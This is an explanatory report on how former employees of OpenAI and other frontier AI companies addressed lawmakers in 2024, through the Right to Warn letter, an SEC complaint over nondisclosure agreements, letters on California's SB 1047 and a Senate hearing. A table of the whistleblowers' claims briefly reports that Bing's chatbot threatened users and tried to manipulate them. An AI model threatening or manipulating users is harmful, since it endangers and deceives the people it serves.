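# Testimony and letters to lawmakers by former employees of frontier AI companies

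## How former employees came to address lawmakers in 2024

Since the summer of 2024, former employees of the leading artificial intelligence companies have testified before legislatures and written to governors, legislators and attorneys general about how those companies handle safety. Many of them had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and others at Google and Anthropic. These companies are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All have made safety commitments, which are public promises about testing, securing or limiting those models. Some commitments are voluntary, such as those OpenAI and other companies made to the White House in July 2023, and the law now requires others.

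Outsiders can read a company's promises but see very little of what it does to keep them. Much of the testing happens in-house before release, and only the company's own records show how much computing power a safety team gets. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Officials checking whether a company has kept its promises therefore rely partly on people who have worked there, often at second hand. As late as September 2026, Senator Blumenthal (2026) based questions to OpenAI on a staff member's remark printed in *Time* magazine. How much to trust such a statement depends on the form in which it was made and on whether anyone could check it.

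### The forms that testimony and letters take

Oral testimony is what a witness says at a hearing, usually a short statement followed by answers to questions. Written testimony is the prepared statement the witness files with the committee, and it is usually longer than the spoken one. An oath is a formal promise to tell the truth, and a witness who then knowingly lies about a material point can be prosecuted for perjury. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. An open letter is addressed to particular people, but its signatories publish it so that the public can read it too. A letter to a governor usually urges the governor to sign or veto a bill that the legislature has passed. An attorney general enforces existing law, so a letter to one has to identify a law and explain how a company may be breaking it.

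Several of the exchanges in the summer of 2024 began with a letter from a lawmaker. A senator or representative can send a company questions with a deadline, but without a subpoena the company can choose how much to answer. Representative Casar (2026), for example, complained that OpenAI had answered his questions about cybersecurity incidents without releasing the logs he had asked for.

A first-hand claim describes something the speaker saw, did or heard at the company, which records or colleagues could confirm or refute. A judgement is the speaker's opinion or forecast, which experience inside a company may inform but cannot prove. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose job was to forecast AI progress, gave the New York Times an example of each in June 2024, in a story the NZ Herald reprinted.

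Kokotajlo's first-hand claim concerned Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. The companies' joint "deployment safety board" was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, Kokotajlo said, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but in August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported that an employee had asked a member of OpenAI's board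 of directors whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned in many hours of briefing. The core of Kokotajlo's claim therefore held up, although he knew part of it only by word of mouth.

Kokotajlo estimated a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. No email or meeting record at OpenAI could prove that estimate right or wrong, so readers have to weigh it by his reasons and his record as a forecaster. People who leave these companies often combine personal judgements with claims that others could confirm. For example, Kokotajlo also told the Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do anything a human can. Colleagues could confirm that the company was racing, but calling it reckless was his opinion.

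### Departures in May and an open letter in June

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people before such systems existed. Sutskever had announced his departure a couple of days earlier. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

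Leike's best-known line was his judgement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In the same posts, which Lawfare quotes, he made a more checkable claim, that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power). When OpenAI set up the team in 2023, it publicly pledged to put 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured into this work. Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the pledge. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for the specialised chips that AI research needs. Sutskever made no such complaint, and wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

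More people left after them. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by late August. But Leike had complained publicly and the sources on computing power had spoken to a reporter, so members of Congress learned of both complaints the same way everyone else did.

The Right to Warn letter came out on 4 June 2024. It has thirteen signatories, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Seven gave their names, among them Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February. The other six, four of whom still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the text. The signatories addressed the companies, whom they asked to commit to four principles:

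1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
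4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

The signatories justified their requests by arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who believed that a company was about to release a dangerous model might have no violation to report and therefore no protection for speaking up. Confidentiality agreements also barred people from complaining to anyone but the company itself.

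The letter offered little evidence about any company's conduct, and critics noticed at once. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, pointed out that the Times story carried one specific complaint, the India test, which Microsoft was then still denying. It also acknowledged that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. The Times raised a different doubt, noting that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. Those ties are a fair reason to be careful with a 70 per cent forecast, but they have much less bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review.

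OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for concerns. Lawmakers learned little from the letter about what went on inside OpenAI, but they did learn that four people then working there were willing to sign a public statement that they could not speak freely. The letter also clearly described a gap in whistleblower law that a legislature could fill. Kokotajlo told the Times that he did not expect self-regulation to be enough and wanted lawmakers to step in.

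### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Meanwhile, one or more OpenAI insiders had filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor protection laws. The complaint was about the agreements OpenAI had its staff sign. On 1 July 2024, their lawyers followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (Associated Press, 2024) described the complaint as recently filed at that point.

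The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024) summarised its clients' case in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*. It alleged four violations:

- OpenAI's ban on disparagement had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
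- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC. OpenAI had begun to withdraw some of the terms by then, but the lawyers argued that this should not settle the matter. They cited a 2015 case in which the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over similar language even though KBR had agreed to fix it.

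Whistleblowers sent the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of work on whistleblower protection, and his office gave it to reporters, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. The Washington Post, which broke the story on 13 July, also got its copy from a congressional source.

The press had reported in May that OpenAI could strip departing employees of their shares if they criticised the company. Lawmakers now received a new and more serious allegation, that employees had to ask the company's permission before talking to federal authorities. Such a requirement would warn the company of every report in advance. The allegation also rested on better evidence than most of what insiders said that summer. The lawyers told Gensler that their clients had attached the agreements as exhibits, so the SEC could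 read the disputed clauses. The public could not read them because the law firm kept the details of the complaint confidential to protect its clients. Law360 noted that it was unclear whether the agreements were still in force.

### Letters from Congress and OpenAI's answers

On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators wrote to Altman: the Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and the independent Angus King. They asked twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August. Several of the questions raised complaints that insiders had already made in the press. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to give 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research, and if not, what share that research was getting. They asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and to say whether employees had raised concerns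 about cybersecurity. They also asked whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release.

The senators' footnotes cite newspaper and magazine stories, several of OpenAI's own web pages and a White House fact sheet, but no document or statement that an insider had given them directly. When they asked about computing power, the senators cited the Fortune story in which people close to the team had already answered the question.

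Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. NDTV reported that he wrote that OpenAI would keep honouring its promise to put 20 per cent of its computing resources into safety research over multiple years. He said the pledge covered safety work across the whole company and had never been meant for a single team. Altman posted much the same on X the next day.

This was the most informative part of the reply because it explained how OpenAI interpreted its commitment. Under that interpretation, Leike's team could lack computing power without OpenAI breaking its pledge. OpenAI announced the pledge in July 2023 with a four-year term, so nobody could prove a breach before 2027. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more. In their answers about the pledge, neither Kwon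 nor Altman said how much computing power any safety team had received.

When senators asked OpenAI in 2024 about its commitment of computing power to the Superalignment team, they received only the company's own account. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told the journalists Farrow and Marantz, in a passage that Zvi reproduces, that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

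Some of Kwon's other answers added to the public record. He said that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. He said the anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", began in March 2024, before the departures. He wrote that OpenAI was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model. He also said the company had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of GPT-4o, which it had released in May.

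The senators asked whether OpenAI could punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. That assurance did not quite answer their question, because a former employee could keep every share and still have no way to sell them.

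He also pointed to a new safety and security committee that was reviewing the company's processes. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* noted, as a reason for caution, that OpenAI board members, including Altman, led the committee.

Grassley (2024) sent OpenAI his own letter on 1 August, with a deadline of 15 August. He requested copies of the company's revised agreements and asked how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. That last question came directly from the insiders' letter to the SEC. If the agreements required consent, OpenAI should have had a record of employees asking for it, though a count of zero could have meant that nobody had dared to ask.

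Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for records in calls on 19 and 29 July. The company had not provided them when he wrote, his spokesperson said in the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a Washington Post story. An OpenAI spokesperson told the same newspaper that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, but she did not give the number of requests. Grassley had also cited reports that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. The company had already responded to this claim, saying that it "didn't cut corners" but conceding that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

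Warren and Trahan wrote on 8 August, pressing for specifics on Kwon's reply and requesting answers by 22 August. They asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone who used it had faced discipline. Kwon had written that the employee handbook now allowed disclosures to government, so they asked which document would govern if the handbook and a signed agreement conflicted. He had also written that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability, and they asked what that level was. They asked whether the AI Safety Institute would be able to delay or stop a release, or only to look at the model early. They requested a full account of every time a product had bypassed safety review, citing the India test as an example. Their final questions were about Altman's private investments in companies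 that did business with OpenAI.

These questions were better than the July ones because OpenAI could have answered most of them with a number or a document. If OpenAI replied, neither the company nor the two lawmakers seem to have published the response.

Warren and Trahan also made a mistake that shows the risk of relying on newspapers for insiders' views. They wrote that current and former employees had declared in an open letter "last month" that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The open letter was two months old by then and did not contain those words. Kokotajlo wrote them in an email to his team when he quit in April, and the Times quoted the email in its story about the open letter. Kokotajlo and Saunders soon addressed lawmakers under their own names, in a letter about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety duties of companies that develop very large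 AI models.

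## Letters supporting California's SB 1047, August and September 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly had until 31 August to pass it too. Members of Congress had so far only asked OpenAI questions, but in California former employees could support a specific bill that would turn some of the companies' safety commitments into law.

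### What the bill required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds.

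The duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A developer would have had to:

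- write a safety and security protocol before training began, follow it, and publish it with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed;
- be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- test the model before releasing it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- send the attorney general a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

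The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million. A violation without such harm or threat could still lead to a court order, but not this penalty.

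The whistleblower section dealt with the gap in the law that the Right to Warn letter had described. A developer of a covered model could not stop employees, by contract or any other means, from reporting to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. These protections applied if the employee had reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever used it monthly updates on the investigation.

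Insiders clearly influenced the bill's whistleblower protections. The committee's June analysis begins with three paragraphs from the Right to Warn letter. The bill then protected only reports to the attorney general that a company was out of compliance, and Wiener had agreed to expand the protection. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the whistleblower protections because insiders said they felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The clause on risks that break no law appears in the final text but not in the June summary.

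Kokotajlo went further, telling the same reporters that if the bill had been in force in 2022, it would have prevented the early use of GPT-4 in India or led an employee to report it promptly. The final text does not support this claim. GPT-4 was well below the threshold for covered models, so neither the safety rules nor the whistleblower section would have applied to OpenAI in 2022. His argument works better for later and larger models. A company that skipped a review required by its published protocol would have broken the law, and an employee could have reported it.

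### OpenAI's letter of opposition

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and signed by Jason Kwon. He wrote that the company supported the goal of developing frontier AI safely, but that the federal government should regulate it. He argued that the risk of AI helping someone build a weapon is a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the few available specialists. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

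To show that Washington was already acting, Kwon cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments to the White House and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He said the bills concerned the US AI Safety Institute, access to research resources and AI education, and did not describe any of them as requiring a company to test a model or withhold one.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This is nearly right, although Kwon did object to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and to a new state Board of Frontier Models. He did not call any of the safety duties unreasonable or propose an amendment.

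### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) responded the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the two chambers of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly, and that its lobbying against the bill disappointed but did not surprise them. The PDF is dated 22 August, and the campaign's web copy, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), has the same text dated 23 August.

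The table sorts their main claims by how a legislator could have checked them.

| Claim | Kind | What the PDF links to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or lose vested equity | First-hand, and checkable from documents | A Vox story on the documents |
| GPT-4 went out early in India, against OpenAI's safety procedures | First-hand in part | The New York Times story in which Kokotajlo first said so |
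| Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users and tried to manipulate them | Checkable from public documents | Stories in Time and The New York Times |
| OpenAI claimed strict security controls despite a major breach | Checkable in part | Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and a New York Times story |
| OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | Second-hand | A story on an interview with the colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner |
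| Prominent safety researchers left | Checkable from public documents | Jan Leike's posts on X |
| Nothing catastrophic has happened only because truly dangerous systems do not exist yet | Judgement | Nothing |
| Congress has said it will not pass meaningful AI regulation | Checkable from public documents | A Punchbowl News story about Representative Steve Scalise |
| OpenAI threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act, then stayed | Checkable from public documents | Stories by Reuters and the BBC |
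| Developers had already agreed to most of what SB 1047 required | Checkable from public documents | Nothing |
| OpenAI's complaints about the bill do not seem to be in good faith | Judgement | Nothing |

The claim about equity is the strongest, because both men had left OpenAI and were describing what the company had asked of them, and the documents were public. However, they did not mention that OpenAI had since dropped the terms, which would have mattered to a legislator deciding whether the problem still existed.

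The India claim looks better supported than it was, because the link leads only to Kokotajlo's own account from June. That account was partly second-hand, but he and Saunders stated all of it as fact in the letter. They also left out that Microsoft had run the test, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI itself had released the model in India.

Their point about security was good, although neither man claimed to have seen the breach. Altman had told senators in May 2023 about OpenAI's strict internal controls. The Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023, though not into the systems where it builds its models. Legislators could therefore compare Altman's testimony with the later reporting. Aschenbrenner's dismissal is much harder to judge, because the letter relied on his own account of why he was fired.

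Some of the political claims were also weaker than they sounded. Scalise's opposition mattered a great deal because he was House majority leader, but he could not speak for all of Congress. The comparison with Europe was premature because the AI Act had come into force only that month. The letter also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would "obviously" comply with and "aggressively support all regulation". The quotation comes from the complaint in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Altman wrote the words in a 2015 email, before the company existed.

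Saunders and Kokotajlo described the bill accurately. They explained that companies could redact their published protocols, that the bill protected disclosures to officials but not to the press, and that a company that misled the public could face consequences if this led to harm or an imminent threat. They also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", as techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* records.

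Almost everything the two men wrote about OpenAI had already appeared in the press, but legislators learned that two former employees were willing to cite it to the state's leaders, under their own names, as a reason to pass SB 1047. Saunders made his case to a U.S. Senate subcommittee the following month.

### Had OpenAI already accepted these duties?

Saunders and Kokotajlo's most serious charge in the letter was that OpenAI was opposing requirements it had "already largely agreed to" in its commitments to the White House and at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. If so, they argued, its opposition raised questions about how strong those commitments were.

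Several of OpenAI's earlier promises roughly match requirements in the bill. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would have models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and that it would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a model. In Seoul it promised to publish a safety framework, to define which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The bill's corresponding provisions were its rules on testing, cybersecurity and the safety protocol, and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

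The bill also required yearly outside audits, reports to an attorney general within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down on demand and protection for staff who went to the government, none of which OpenAI had promised. Nor could any official fine the company for breaking a voluntary promise. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi judged that the bill mainly added transparency to existing law. Saunders and Kokotajlo acknowledged that the main difference between the bill and the voluntary commitments was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping their commitments and would answer for it if they did not.

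Because of that difference, a company could accept a duty and still oppose a law that enforces it. A company that promises to take reasonable care decides for itself how much care is reasonable. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that later, perhaps after a disaster, and even a careful company that meant to keep its promise might fear that.

But Kwon objected to California as the regulator instead of making this argument, and he did not say which of the bill's duties OpenAI would accept in a federal law. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, grants that any given regulation can be bad, but complains that OpenAI offered only one specific criticism and never said it would support the bill if that were fixed. Both sides also cited the White House commitments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024) used these commitments,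 which many of its members had signed, as a reason to wait for a national approach.

In a short reply to its former employees, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The company also restated its preference for federal rules. Its complaint has some merit, because Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman opposed regulation once "actual regulation is on the table", although Kwon's letter said that OpenAI supported federal regulation. But they had also pointed out that the federal efforts OpenAI cited would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a dangerous product, and OpenAI's reply did not address that. The charge of inconsistency therefore stands for the duties that overlap,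 but the two men could not prove the charge of bad faith, which is a guess about motives.

### The employee statement of 9 September

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, leaving the decision to him. On the same day, current and former employees of frontier developers published a statement supporting it.

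The statement's signatories believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported around 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike. The San Francisco Standard counted at least 113, of whom 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill.

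The 37 signatories who publicly contradicted their current employers are the most informative part of the count. By contrast, the four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in June did so anonymously. The other 76 or so had less to lose, since they had either left companies that opposed the bill or worked at places that did not oppose it. Rob Keele, for example, was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had already said that California should probably pass the bill.

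The signatures show that some employees of the opposing companies dissented, but not how many. Google and Meta alone employed well over a hundred thousand people, most of whom had nothing to do with frontier models, so dividing 37 by the total workforce would be meaningless. The share of researchers working on those models who supported the bill would be more useful, but nobody had surveyed them. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, worried about their jobs, or never seen it. The count is therefore a minimum for support among staff, and it doesn't establish whether supporters were a majority or a fringe.

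The signatories did not report anything they had seen at work. Their forecast of severe risks was a judgement that many outside experts had also made. Their view that testing was feasible deserves more weight, because some of them worked for companies that ran such tests, but they did not name the tests or explain how reliable they were.

### What opponents argued

One of the main disputes was whether anyone could test for these harms. Two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill depended on were "significantly underdeveloped". They thought there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law. NetChoice (2024), an industry group, and seven other organisations urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had ever misused a general-purpose model to cause mass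 casualties.

Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that OpenAI's lapses had not caused catastrophic harm, but said the dangerous systems had not been built yet. That is a sensible reason to prepare early, but legislators had to trust their forecast that such systems were coming. The September signatories contradicted Lofgren and Eshoo on testing without addressing their reasons.

Saunders and Kokotajlo responded more fully to the objections about federal regulation and companies leaving the state. They wrote that waiting for Congress was not realistic, and that if Congress did act, federal law could override California's. The bill contained a clause giving way to federal law. They added that the bill's requirements would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape them by moving its headquarters. Eight Democrats in Congress had also raised the possibility that companies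 might "simply not release models in California", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The two men did not address this separately, except to note that OpenAI had not followed through on a similar warning to Europe.

They said nothing about several other objections:

- Open-source developers feared liability for what strangers did with models they had given away. The shutdown rule no longer covered copies outside a developer's control, but the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm.
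- NetChoice and its allies wanted the law to punish people who misused AI instead of regulating how companies developed it.
- The same groups called the cost threshold unworkable, because large customers negotiate their own prices for cloud computing and an "average market price" would be hard to establish.
- Lofgren argued, in a letter quoted by CalChamber (2024), that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and non-consensual deepfakes.

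Most of these are questions of law, economics or priorities, on which a former OpenAI researcher has no special authority. Insiders knew most about how companies treat staff who raise concerns, and they met little resistance on that subject. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about the whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers, The Markup found. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed the bill but said they would support those provisions, "especially given recent reporting", and cited the Washington Post's story about the complaint to the SEC.

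### How officials used the letters, and the veto

Supporters of the bill had been citing insiders' accounts since June. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told California's leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that employees' reports of "reckless" development showed why whistleblower protections were necessary. They also pointed out that the large developers had already promised many of the bill's measures. The committee's analysts had made a similar point in June, so Saunders and Kokotajlo were repeating a familiar argument, though with more authority because they had worked at the company.

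There is little evidence that their letter influenced the legislature. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. The release quoted Hinton and named Bengio as a supporter but did not mention the two former employees. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, however, listed former OpenAI whistleblowers among the bill's supporters. The votes don't suggest influence either, since the Senate had approved the bill almost unanimously before any of these letters, and the number of senators voting against it rose from one in May to nine in August.

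Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention the letters from insiders or discuss the whistleblower section.

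Newsom did reject OpenAI's main argument, however. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. On that question he was closer to Saunders and Kokotajlo than to Kwon. Neither group of insiders had tried to answer the objection he gave for the veto. The September signatories had assumed that the most powerful models were the ones to worry about, and had not explained why a law should start with them.

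After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draw up a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener tried again with that bill in 2025.

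## The Senate hearing of 17 September 2024

On 17 September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding on SB 1047, Saunders and three other former insiders testified in Washington before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The hearing was meant to explore "guardrails to protect consumers from the harms of AI" and draw on the witnesses' first-hand experience, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office.

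The two senators were also working on their own law. A year earlier they had published a framework that would require companies developing high-risk AI to get a licence and disclose more about their systems. An independent body would oversee the companies, which would be liable if their products broke privacy or civil rights law or caused other harm. Altman had testified at the subcommittee's first AI hearing, in May 2023, and Hawley said that the executives who had made rosy predictions there always seemed to have a financial interest in them. He told the witnesses that this hearing would start to test those promises.

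Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), which Tech Policy Press published the next day, shows Blumenthal asking all four witnesses to stand and take an oath together. It does not include their answers, only his "Very good, thank you" before the first witness begins. The people who signed open letters that summer were not under oath, so they could not have faced a perjury charge over what they wrote.

No company sent a witness. All four witnesses and the two senators in charge wanted regulation, so the questions were mostly friendly and no one rebutted the testimony.

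### The four witnesses

William Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee to testify. He had spent three years on the alignment team that became Superalignment, and he resigned in February 2024. Helen Toner was never an employee. From 2021 until November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman, she sat on the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI. At the time of the hearing she was a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that she had helped found.

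Margaret Mitchell had joined Google as a researcher in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team. By the time of the hearing she worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but she spoke on her own behalf. David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams. He taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and advised a group that had helped write two Californian bills on election deepfakes.

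Late in the hearing, Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left AI companies because of concerns about safety. Saunders gave that reason, and Toner did not object when Hawley said that she had felt unable to oversee Altman properly, but Mitchell and Harris did not tell the senators why they had left.

### Saunders on security, testing and timing

Saunders's most serious first-hand claim was that, for long periods, OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He warned that foreign adversaries would want to steal an AGI system.

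As a member of the technical staff, he was in a good position to know what he could access, and colleagues or access records could have shown whether he was right. But he did not describe the vulnerabilities or say when they existed, whether he had reported them, or whether OpenAI had since fixed them. Disclosing some of this in public would have been unwise, but he could have offered it to the committee in private.

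He explained the weakness later, when Blumenthal asked what behaviour the companies rewarded. He said one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. This explanation is more useful than his general statement that the company did not prioritise security, because it identifies a goal that competed with security.

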